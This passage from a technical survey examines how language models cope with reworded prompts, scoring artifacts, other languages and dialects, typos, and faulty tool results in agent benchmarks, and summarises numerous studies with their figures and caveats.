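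These results don't really conflict with the failure of rewriting in *Mind the Gap*. Agrawal and colleagues started from altered instructions chosen because they hurt the model's performance, and each had an intact original that a rewrite could try to recover. Most of the customers' messages in *Mind the Gap* had nothing wrong with them, so rewriting them could do little good and might lose information.

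A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let p be the share of prompts that a model gets wrong only because of how they are written, r the share of those that rewriting fixes, and h the share of other, correctly answered prompts that rewriting spoils. If the model would get every prompt right in its ideal form, rewriting helps when

p × r > (1 − p) × h

Suppose p is 5% and r is 60%. Rewriting then fixes 3% of all prompts, and it does more harm than good if it spoils more than about 3.2% of the other 95%. Leaving apparently clear prompts alone reduces that risk, but only if the check for clarity is accurate.

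The amount of computation needed for correction also depends on the setting. A company that sorts a million reviews with one instruction needs to correct that instruction only once. A chat service would have to correct every message, so its users would wait longer for answers.

### Adjusting the answer instead

Some methods leave the prompt's meaning alone and change how the model's answer is chosen. Batch calibration corrects a model's general lean towards one answer. It takes the log probability of each possible answer and subtracts that answer's average over a batch of inputs:

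adjusted score = log p(answer | input) − average log p(answer) over the batch

Suppose one layout makes a model favour "positive" for film reviews, with an average log probability of −0.3 for "positive" and −1.4 for "negative". For one review, the log probabilities are −0.6 for "positive" and −0.8 for "negative", so the model would answer "positive". Subtracting the averages gives −0.3 and 0.6, which changes the answer to "negative".

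Batch calibration was the best method for reducing spread in the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues. It significantly reduced spread for six of the eight models, raised average accuracy for all eight and added almost no computing time. But it works only for classification, and it assumes that the answers are fairly evenly distributed. If nine in ten reviews are positive, the method treats the model's correct expectation of positive reviews as a bias. When the researchers made one category account for 90% of the examples, batch calibration's performance fell more than that of any other method.

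Template ensembling runs the same question in several layouts and averages the probabilities. It significantly reduced the spread for four models but lowered accuracy, because a single bad layout can pull down the average. With two possible answers, for example, the correct one might get probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 in three layouts. The average is 0.43, so the ensemble picks the wrong answer, even though the correct one was more likely in two of the layouts. A majority vote avoids this and also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available, but three layouts still require three times as many model calls as one.

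Sensitivity-aware decoding penalises answers that change easily. It makes small changes to the input, measures how much the predictions vary and picks the answer with the highest value of

α × P(answer) − (1 − α) × s

where s is the variation and α sets the size of the penalty. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) reports that this worked much better with a bare prompt than with other prompts. It needs several runs per question, and it ranked last of five methods in the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, who used a simplified version.

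They also tested two larger models from 2024–25 on ten of the tasks.

| Model | Median accuracy | Spread | Spread with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

The larger models were much steadier on average, though their accuracy still varied by 8 to 10 points on some tasks. They were also trained differently from the small models, so size may not be why they were steadier.

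### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

A model can answer correctly and still be marked wrong. For example, a scoring program that checks for a single letter may reject "The answer is Paris". Rewording a question can therefore lower a model's score by changing the form of its answer, even if the answer is still correct.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from this kind of scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 paraphrased prompt templates each. On a set of science questions, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90%, depending on the template, when the scoring program took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. When Gemini 2.0 Flash instead compared the model's written answers with the correct ones, the average score across templates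 was 90%, and the standard deviation fell from 28 points to about half a point. Model rankings also became more stable.

Rigid scoring doesn't always make results less steady. On a mathematics test, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as those from the language-model judge. Seleznyov and colleagues found the opposite pattern for Gemma 2. Its results were steadier when they compared the probabilities of the options than when they matched its written answer against the expected text, so neither method is reliable for every model and prompt.

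A language model used as the judge may itself be sensitive to the wording of its instructions, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out. In a small test described in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of responses to ten questions under two equivalent judging prompts. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts for eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. However, choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking an answer against a known solution, and Hua and colleagues got nearly identical scores from a second judge.

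Hua and colleagues also had people check 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions in all 12 wordings. Across the benchmarks, 73% of questions had the same result in every wording, which they take as evidence that wording hardly matters. But even with people marking the answers, the model was right in some wordings and wrong in others for the other 27% of questions. On GPQA, this happened for 48% of questions. Gains and losses can cancel out in an average, but someone who asks a question once can still get a wrong answer because of how they worded it.

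The objection applies to NVIDIA's results. Nathawani writes that small changes in wording led models to format their answers incorrectly, so they failed the scoring even when they could solve the problem. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting. That is useful when another program has to read the answer, but a person would usually have understood the badly formatted answer anyway.

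### Tone and medical advice

Formatting is a less likely explanation when a change of tone leads a model to give different advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) found that language models' treatment recommendations became less consistent when medical messages were changed in ways that have no clinical meaning, such as adding typos or informal language. According to MIT News, the problem was worse in conversations between a model and a patient, which is how patients would normally use a medical chatbot. The researchers also examined how the changes affected patients of different genders.

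In follow-up work, the same changes didn't affect the accuracy of human clinicians, which suggests that the altered messages still contained what a reader needed to give good advice.

Gourabathina stresses which way a model errs, because failing to recommend a needed visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one. Average accuracy can stay the same while the more harmful errors increase. Suppose a model gives wrong advice to 10 of 100 patients, sending five to a doctor needlessly and telling five who need care to stay at home. If informal wording changes the split to two and eight, accuracy is still 90%, but three more patients miss the care they need.

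Like other tests of finished models, this one can't show whether different training data would have helped. Tidying the messages first may not help, because rewriting can change their meaning. If a patient writes "chest kinda tight since this morning, prob nothing", a rewriting model might produce "I have mild chest discomfort". This is better written, but it omits when the symptom began and adds a judgement that it is mild.

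## Prompts in other languages, dialects and mixtures

Post-training data that favours standard English may include few prompts in Bengali or Nigerian English, even well-written ones. If a user asks in Portuguese how hot Lisbon will be tomorrow, a model trained on such data could misunderstand the question and give today's temperature. Or it could give the right forecast in English, or reply correctly in Portuguese but omit a heat warning it would have given an English speaker.

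A single score can hide which of these failures occurred. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), researchers used only English data to train models to forget certain information. Qwen2 then answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. It scored zero in every other language on metrics that compare an answer's wording with a reference, and those zeros could easily be mistaken for successful forgetting. Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, did not switch languages.

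### Answers in the wrong language

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built a benchmark of 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. Some prompts are in the language the user wants, and others are in English but ask for a reply in another language. A program identifies the language of each line in the reply, and the main measure is

line-level pass rate = replies with every line in the right language / all replies

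A separate measure covers stray words. Neither checks whether the reply is correct or useful.

These are the average pass rates for prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

The base models' scores overstate their usefulness, since a base model can stay in the right language without answering the question. The base version of Command R often translated the prompt instead of answering it. Even so, the tuned Llama models were nearly useless to anyone who wanted a reply in Korean or Hindi.

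Marchisio and colleagues suspected that Llama's tuning data was mostly English. To test this, they tuned the Command R base model once on English data and once on the same data with other languages added.

| Training added to the base model | Pass rate, prompt in the user's language | Pass rate, English prompt asking for another language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8% | 78.3% |
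| English instruction and preference tuning | 74.3% | 85.7% |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 98.3% | 78.2% |
| Multilingual instruction and preference tuning | 98.9% | 89.4% |

This is strong evidence that English-only tuning can do harm, because the base model was the same each time. The remedy was a small change, since 90% of the multilingual instruction data was still English. When the prompt was in English, adding languages at the instruction stage made no difference, probably because the model mainly needed to follow an English instruction such as "Reply in French".

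Llama 3.1 70B passed 99.0% of the time across all 15 languages when the prompt was in the user's language, compared with 46.0% for Llama 3. But its pass rate was 81.4% when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 also switched languages frequently, mostly to English.

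How common the problem looks in newer models depends on whether English words count as errors. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. It found that 96.7% of replies were entirely in the right language if English words were ignored, but 63.3% if every English word counted as an error. Ignoring English words misses the most common failure of the Llama models in 2024, while counting them all penalises acronyms and technical terms that a Korean or Japanese writer might use anyway.

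*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports on the points where Qwen3 8B was liable to switch languages. A token in the wrong language ranked first 57% of the time, but a token in the right language ranked in the top three 99% of the time. Most switches are therefore probably not caused by a lack of ability in the right language.

Using more instruction tuning to stop models replying in the wrong language can make them less accurate on other tests. When Choo and colleagues tuned their four models on multilingual instructions, the share of replies in the right language, ignoring English words, rose to 99.1%, but average accuracy on other tests fell from 58.4% to 50.7%. Their own method finds the first wrong-language token in a reply and, among the 16 most probable tokens at that position, makes those that lead to the wrong language less likely. It reached 99.2% and kept accuracy at 58.1%. The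 models had already been through post-training, so the loss from ordinary tuning may be due more to replacing good training with weaker data than to multilingual data as such.

### How little multilingual data is enough?

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, started with 4,640 English examples, 1,000 of them from LIMA, and translated them by machine into 11 languages. They then tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on different mixtures. Their score for each language came from a larger PaLM 2 model, which compared the replies with those of a model tuned entirely on that language:

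score = 100 × (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

A score of 50 therefore means that the two models were equally good. Replacing 40 English examples with examples in the other 11 languages, fewer than four per language, substantially raised the non-English scores. In a second experiment with five of those languages, a similarly small replacement also helped with six languages absent from the tuning data. A model tuned on equal shares of all 12 languages matched or beat the single-language models in eight languages, although it had a twelfth as many examples in each language.

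An earlier paper, *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar conclusion. It tuned models on Alpaca and machine translations of it. With the same amount of computation, one multilingual model did at least as well as a separate model for each language.

Shaham and colleagues chose all 12 languages from the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data. If a model already knows Finnish well, a few examples may be enough to show it that it should answer in Finnish, but they can't teach much Finnish to a model that doesn't.

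Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, provide a less favourable case. They found that 13.1% of the instruction data for Tülu 2, a model based on Llama 2 that its developers intended as an English assistant, was in other languages. Most of this came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. After tuning, the model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested, and at finding answers in a passage in six of them. But only 71 of roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and the model's Bengali score for finding answers fell by 8.2%.

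Filtering may have hurt another model, Zephyr, whose instruction data was 99.9% English. Its scores for finding answers in a passage fell significantly in six of the nine languages. Starling, which shares Zephyr's base model but had more varied tuning data, improved in most of them. Ryan and colleagues compared released models, so they could not isolate the cause.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how much data a poorly covered language needs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a random quarter of the training examples worked almost as well as the full set. But that quarter contained over 15,000 examples, thousands of times as many as Shaham and colleagues used per language. The claim that a few dozen examples are enough is therefore well supported only for languages the base model already handles well.

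### Dialects of English

Tuning can make a model more accurate for speakers of every dialect and still widen the accuracy gap between dialects. Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. They cut each transcript just before the correct guess and had models guess the word. The Mistral base model was right about 8% of the time for US, Indian and Nigerian players alike. Instruction tuning on UltraChat raised its accuracy by 29.3 points for US players, 20.3 for Nigerian players and 15.2 for Indian players. Preference tuning had a much smaller effect. Across the models tested, the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to 17.1.

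The gap before tuning may have been small only because the model almost always failed, which left little room to do worse on one dialect than on another. Tuning may therefore have exposed a weakness left by pretraining. The three groups also played separate games, so some transcripts may have contained better hints.

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining three models on 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. Using the same prompts, they then tuned each model either on standard English responses or on responses that a program had rewritten in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. One of their tests, VALUE, uses language-understanding questions converted into African American English.

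| Model | Original score | After extra pretraining | Then tuned on standard responses | Then tuned on dialect responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 52.9 to 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 45.4 to 48.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 48.9 to 50.6 |

Standard responses worked better for Qwen, and dialect responses worked better for the other two. The test dialect was not one of the three in the tuning data, so these scores measure general tolerance of dialect. Painter and colleagues were mainly interested in what the models write, and human judges usually recognised the Indian and Northern British responses as more dialectal than ordinary ones, but not the Australian ones. Neither result shows the effect of putting more dialect into the prompts.

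*DialectLLM* (2026) reports that tuning Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on conversations that include dialect raised first-turn accuracy from 30% to about 90%. On one task, Qwen reached 47% with 1.2% of the training data and 93% with 10%. However, the test conversations had the same source and format as the training data, and there was no comparison model tuned on standard English conversations, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from learning the format. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) also found that training on dialect data substantially improved translation from Japanese dialects.

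Models can be adapted to a dialect during use as well as through training data. In *Harnessing Test-time Adaptation for NLU tasks Involving Dialects of English* (2025), researchers did this for Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English. The adaptation always improved models trained on standard American English, and these adapted models often beat models trained on dialect data.

### Prompts that switch language mid-sentence

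Many bilingual people mix languages when they write. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imitated this by replacing nouns in English test questions with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones. They tested eight tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 59% to 48% with Arabic nouns and to 51% or 52% with the others. The 70-billion-parameter version's score fell only from 70% to 66% or 67%. Replacing about 20% of words at random, without regard to grammar, lowered scores by roughly the same amount.

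Adding English words to text in other languages often raised scores instead. Mistral 7B scored 35% on Arabic questions and 48% when some of the nouns were in English. ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic, rose only from 51% to 52%. The English words apparently helped most when the model was weak in the surrounding language. Mohamed and colleagues also found that tuning on mixed-language text recovered part of the loss where mixing had lowered scores.

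*Beyond Bilingual Transfer* (Asano, Baek and Yamasaki, 2026) compared two tuning sets of 200,000 examples each. Each example in the first set was in English, Japanese, Korean or Chinese, while those in the second switched languages from sentence to sentence. Gemma 2 2B averaged 78.1% on reading comprehension in the four languages after tuning on the mixed examples, compared with 73.5% after tuning on the single-language ones. Gains on Qwen2 1.5B were smaller and less consistent.

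The separate-language dataset listed all its English examples first, then the Japanese, Korean and Chinese ones. If the training program kept that order, the order may have lowered that dataset's score in the comparison. Each test question was in a single language, so the experiment shows that mixed examples can improve general multilingual ability, but it didn't test whether they help with mixed prompts.

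### Typos outside English

Typos can hurt models more in some languages than in others. Liu and colleagues used MulTypo, the program that imitates keyboard slips, to add typos at a 10% rate, and found these relative drops in performance, averaged over tasks.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
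| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

A negative figure means that the score rose. Qwen lost 17.5% of its score in Bengali (6.7 points) and 5.6% in English (3.5 points). It lost a smaller share in French, German, Russian and Arabic than in English, although Liu and colleagues describe English as consistently among the most robust languages. OLMo's small drop in Bengali doesn't show robustness, because its clean score there was only 20.3. Small differences between languages are also unreliable, because the languages had different sets of tests.

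MulTypo doesn't cover Chinese, which people usually type by entering a word in Pinyin, its pronunciation in Latin letters, and picking the word from a list. The words for "mileage" and "course", for example, are both typed as "licheng". For *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people retype test questions quickly without correcting mistakes. In a sample, 56% of the errors came from picking the wrong word and 44% from mistyping the Pinyin. Ten speakers with different regional accents also read the questions aloud into their phones, and speech recognition software transcribed the recordings. In a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, typing changed 18.8% of the characters and speech changed 30.9%.

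The researchers tuned RoBERTa-wwm, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on clean data, then tuned it again with extra examples in which a program had replaced characters with others that sound the same. For the question pairs, the table gives the average of the accuracy on pairs with the same meaning and the accuracy on pairs with different meanings.

| Task | Training data | Clean | Typed | Spoken |
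|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs | Clean | 72.3 | 62.3 | 57.8 |
| Question pairs | Errors added | 70.1 | 62.4 | 59.0 |
| Reading comprehension | Clean | 69.8 | 60.8 | 56.0 |
| Reading comprehension | Errors added | 59.3 | 53.0 | 48.3 |

Si and colleagues report that the added errors raised accuracy on pairs of typed questions with the same meaning from 42.8% to 48.3%. But accuracy on pairs with different meanings fell by almost as much, so the model had mostly become more likely to call two questions the same. In reading comprehension, the relative drop from typing errors shrank from 12.8% to 10.6%, but the model scored lower on every version of the test. The artificial errors may have been too unlike real ones, because they replaced single characters, whereas people tended to get whole words wrong. Judges found the human typing errors more plausible 87.5% of the time.

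### Pretraining and tokenization as causes

Command R answered in the wrong language more often after English-only tuning. Pretraining can't explain this change, because the base model was the same, but it may explain why other models don't have this problem. Every version of PaLM 2 that Shaham and colleagues tuned on a single language still replied in the language of the prompt. They suggest that this is because PaLM 2 was pretrained on hundreds of languages, while the original LLaMA was pretrained mostly on English.

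Pretraining is the more likely main cause of failures of understanding. A shortage of Arabic in pretraining would explain why English nouns helped Mistral a lot but ALLaM only a little. The Bengali results are harder to interpret, since a language that is rare in tuning data is often rare in pretraining data too. Adding text late in training isn't an easy remedy, because the extra pretraining in *DiaLLM* lowered scores on the standard English version of the VALUE questions by 6 to 12 points.

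Tokenization can also limit how much noisy training data helps. Si and colleagues compared two BERT models, one with an ordinary tokenizer and one whose tokenizer represents Chinese characters by their Pinyin, so that words that sound alike are represented similarly. Adding errors to the training data changed accuracy on typed question pairs with the same meaning from 49.6% to 49.4% with the ordinary tokenizer, and from 50.9% to 54.2% with the Pinyin one. On spoken questions, accuracy rose by 4.1 points with the ordinary tokenizer and 7.7 with the Pinyin one. Some of these gains may again come from the models answering "same" more often, but the results suggest that a developer could add the right errors to the tuning data and see little benefit because of a tokenizer chosen before pretraining.

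## When tools fail or return bad results

A model that uses tools works in a loop. It reads the conversation so far, writes a tool call, reads the result, and then either makes another call or answers the user. Each result becomes part of the text the model reads before its next step, so one bad result can cause errors in every later step.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to check tomorrow's high in Lisbon and book a restaurant table, outdoors if the high is above 22 °C and indoors otherwise.

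1. The agent asks a weather tool for an hourly forecast.
2. The tool returns the temperatures from midnight to 11:00 and drops the rest. The highest figure in the result is 19 °C. The full forecast has 24 °C at 15:00.
3. The agent takes 19 °C as the day's high and books an indoor table.
4. The agent tells the user that the high will be 19 °C and that the table is booked.

The agent's reply is fluent and agrees with everything the tools returned. A model can often recover a misspelled word from the rest of the sentence, but it can't work out the afternoon's temperatures from the morning's. The agent had to notice that half the day's temperatures were missing and ask again. An agent trained only on runs in which tools return complete results gets no practice doing this.

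### Five kinds of tool fault

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort the faults they found in logs of people using agents into types. They illustrate each type with a tool that looks up a flight reservation. The correct result is an economy booking with one bag and no paid extra bags.

| Fault | What the tool returns |
|---|---|
| Execution failure | An error message: the reservation system is unavailable |
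| Incomplete response | The booking without the cabin class or the number of paid bags |
| Erroneous output | A first-class booking with three bags |
| Misleading signal | The right number of bags, and a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring more for free |
| Redundant information | The booking buried among timestamps, log numbers and debugging data |

The benchmark also adds noise on the user's side, such as vague or contradictory requests and changes of subject. It applies both kinds of noise to two existing sets of customer-service tasks, τ²-bench (shops, airlines and telecoms) and VitaBench (food delivery, in-store services and travel).

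A language model writes the faults. The researchers adjusted its instructions to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, under one condition:

maximise the reference agent's loss of performance, provided that the task remains solvable

The researchers then used the same instructions for every model. The drops in performance therefore reflect deliberately harmful faults, not everyday ones. The paper gives little detail on how the researchers checked that tasks remained solvable, which is hard to judge for some faults. For example, an agent that receives the false first-class booking can discover the error only by looking again or comparing the booking with another record.

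These are scores on τ²-bench, where 1 means success on every task.

| Model | No added noise | Tool noise | User noise | Relative drop, tool noise | Relative drop, user noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 25% | 11% |
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 36% | 10% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 22% | 11% |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 19% | 3% |
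| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 46% | 11% |

All five models are older than the systems on sale in late 2026. Wang and colleagues suggest that tool noise does more harm than noise in user requests because a model can use general knowledge to interpret a badly worded request, while a tool's result is often its only evidence about the outside world. This explanation is plausible for τ²-bench, but on VitaBench GPT-5.2 fell from 0.53 to 0.45 with either kind of noise.

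Execution failures lowered scores the most on average. On the shop tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 73.2% without faults, 34.8% with execution failures, 40.8% with incomplete results and 66.7% with redundant information. For most models, noise in the middle of a run lowered scores more than noise near the start or end. In one table, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two DeepSeek models have identical scores in all six columns, so the detailed figures should be read with some caution.

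Wang and colleagues also blame developers for removing noise from reasoning models' training data. They report that these models are often less robust than others because they build elaborate explanations around false information. But the study didn't vary any training data, and on τ²-bench, turning reasoning on reduced the relative drop in score caused by tool noise from 32% to 22% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 35% to 25% for GLM-4.6.

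### Wrong results that look right

An agent can at least detect a failure when a tool returns an error message. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates these visible errors from results that have the right format but false content, such as a negative number of items in stock. It also separates faults that disappear on the next call from those that last. Its 400 tasks use 270 simulated tools, and every model gets the same fault at the same point in a task. When a fault lasts and no other tool can do the job, stopping sensibly counts as success.

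The researchers ran each faulty task with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned of possible tool failures and outlined ways to recover. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.00 | – | 71.25 | – |
| Visible, temporary | 49.00 | 75.50 | 59.75 | 65.25 |
| Visible, lasting | 27.00 | 39.50 | 30.00 | 42.50 |
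| False content, temporary | 5.75 | 27.75 | 6.75 | 43.25 |
| False content, lasting | 6.00 | 25.25 | 9.00 | 34.00 |

GPT-5.5 completed 70% of tasks without faults. With faults it averaged 31% under the ordinary prompt and 44% with the warning.

A warning in the prompt adds no new skills, so part of the weakness must be that models treat tool results as correct by default. Training on tools that always work could teach a model to rely on them too much, but tests of finished models can't show whether the training had this effect.

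Among the six open models in the study, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 18 points on tasks without faults but only 5 points in the rate of recovery from faults. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models may need separate training in recovery. The six models differ in more than size, so both figures are rough estimates of the effect of size.

### How NoisyAgent adds faults to training

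In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) added faults during reinforcement learning. They applied this method, NoisyAgent, to Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

The model attempts each training task many times. In some attempts the tools work and the simulated user is clear. In the others, a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B, either makes the user vague, inconsistent or long-winded before the attempt starts, or alters some of the tools' results during it. It can replace those results with errors, cut them short, or add false or useless information. The goal of the task stays the same, and an evaluator scores every attempt.

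Training then makes attempts with above-average scores more likely. NoisyAgent computes the average separately for clean and noisy attempts:

advantage = (score − mean score of its group) / standard deviation of its group

Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed, but only one of four noisy ones does. A success scores 1 and a failure 0.

| Attempt | Advantage, all eight averaged together | Advantage, separate averages |
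|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | −1 | −0.58 |

A success despite tool faults counts three times as much as an easy success when separate averages are used, but no more than an easy one when there is a single average. With separate averages, the model is also penalized less for a failure caused by a faulty tool than for a failure with working tools.

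Training starts without noise. The method then tracks

gap = success rate on clean attempts − success rate on noisy attempts

When the gap between clean and noisy success rates falls below 0.05, the method raises the share of noisy attempts, up to half, and makes the noise harder by altering tool results more often and making the user more difficult. For example, the noise increases if a model succeeds in 60% of clean attempts and 57% of noisy ones, but not if the rates are 60% and 45%. A weakness is that a model with success rates of 3% and 1% also passes, even though it hasn't adapted to the noise.

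Chen, Cai and colleagues tested parts of the method on the food-delivery tasks with the smaller model.

| Training | Score with test noise | Score without test noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Adding noise to every attempt removed most of the benefit of training. Most of the method's advantage came from mixing clean and noisy attempts, and gradually raising the difficulty added 1.5 points under noise. The table has no row that isolates the effect of the separate averages.

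The model trained with noise in every attempt lost 10% of its score under test noise, while the model trained without noise lost 25%. However, the model trained with noise scored lower both with and without test noise.

The full method solved 23 shop tasks with noise that the untrained model failed. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered all the information it needed but never took the final action. In one task, the user wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse, and the model found both orders but then began recommending desk lamps. This comparison can't separate the effect of noise in training from the effect of reinforcement learning in general, because the untrained model had neither.

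### Did training on working tools make the model more fragile?

We can check this with the same study. Its clean-trained model used GSPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that NoisyAgent builds on, without added noise. The table shows the share of its clean score that each version of Qwen3 8B lost under test noise, with the loss in points in brackets.

| Tasks | Untrained | Clean-trained | Noise-trained |
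|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.7% (11.19) | 31.6% (14.69) | 23.5% (11.19) |
| Airline | 14.8% (4.00) | 13.3% (5.00) | 5.0% (2.00) |
| Telecom | 6.8% (1.54) | 11.8% (4.61) | 5.9% (2.41) |
| Delivery | 14.5% (2.00) | 24.7% (5.25) | 3.4% (0.75) |
| In-store | 45.2% (7.00) | 34.8% (8.00) | 32.3% (7.75) |
| Travel | 57.1% (1.00) | 38.9% (1.75) | 5.0% (0.25) |

Clean training increased the relative drop on telecom and delivery tasks, made little difference on retail and airline tasks, and reduced it on the other two. The clean-trained model lost more points than the untrained one on every set of tasks, but it also started from higher scores. The travel scores are too low to mean much, since the untrained model solved under 2% of those tasks even without noise.

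Chance could explain the result for delivery. The scores are multiples of a quarter point, as they would be with 100 tasks attempted four times each. If so, the untrained model's 2-point loss is eight attempts out of 400. The larger Qwen3 model did not show the same pattern. Its relative drop on delivery tasks shrank from 15.2% before clean training to 12.8% after it, and grew only on telecom tasks, from 8.3% to 10.5%.

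The comparison between clean-trained and noise-trained models is much more consistent. Noise training reduced the relative drop for all six kinds of task and both model sizes, and it slightly raised the scores without noise. So training on working tools did not reliably make these models more fragile than they were before, but it did leave them more fragile than noise training would have.

How far this extends to other faults is uncertain. Eight of the twelve people who wrote NoisyAgent also worked on *AgentNoiseBench*, and the faults in training are the same kinds as those in the test. NoisyAgent's appendix lists tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench as training data and mentions no split between training and test tasks. The clean-trained and noise-trained models had the same practice with the tasks, so that part of the comparison is fair, but only the noise-trained model had practice with the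 faults.

The Chinese company Meituan reported similar results for its own model in the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026). It added faults to the simulated environments used in reinforcement learning, kept the tasks solvable, and increased the difficulty as the model improved. Training with noise gave equal or slightly better results on standard agent benchmarks and much better results in faulty environments. This is evidence that the method works outside a small experiment, but it is not independent confirmation, because several of the NoisyAgent researchers work at Meituan.

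### Tests by other researchers

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon (2026) simulated nine tool faults in *BENCH2ROBUST*. Six produce a visible error, such as a timeout or a refused login, and three silently return partial, outdated or false data. Each call had a 40% chance of a fault, a severe setting that the researchers say is not an estimate of real failure rates. The researchers tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points.

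They also gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ordinary post-training without their recovery method. The table shows the percentage of 1,339 shop tasks completed. In the last column, the agent had extra tools that could replace broken ones.

| Training | No faults | Faults | Faults, with alternative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 65.3 | 23.2 | 26.4 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 65.3 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
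| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.9 | 23.0 | 24.4 |

Ordinary training barely changed the scores under faults, apart from a loss of about 2 points when alternatives were available. It did not change the scores without faults either, even though most of the test tasks had also been used in training. Because the training had so little effect, this is a weak test of whether clean data does harm.

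The researchers' own method trained the agent to respond to faults in three ways. In some training tasks a retry could succeed, in others the agent had to switch tools, and in the rest nothing could work, so the agent was supposed to stop. During training, the prompt also contained a memory of past faults. It listed how often earlier runs had recovered from each error with each tool, which tools could replace which, and rules such as retrying once first.

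On 402 shop tasks kept out of training, the original model completed 20.1% under faults, or 36.9% with the memory in its prompt. The trained model completed 26.4% without the memory and 40.8% with it. Scores without faults stayed at about 64% or 65%. Supplying good advice at the time of use therefore helped more than training did, at least for this small model. However, the memory was updated after each task with the benchmark's verdict on whether the run had succeeded, which a real service might not have.

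The memory was most useful for visible errors. When the data was false, the memory lowered the completion rate from 33.8% to 29.2%, while the trained model with the same memory reached 39.8%. Little of the learning carried over to new kinds of task. Without the memory, the trained model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool calling. Its gain on telecom tasks was too small to distinguish from chance.

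NoisyAgent averages the scores of clean and noisy attempts separately. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues averaged them together and still improved the model, so separate averages may help but don't seem essential.

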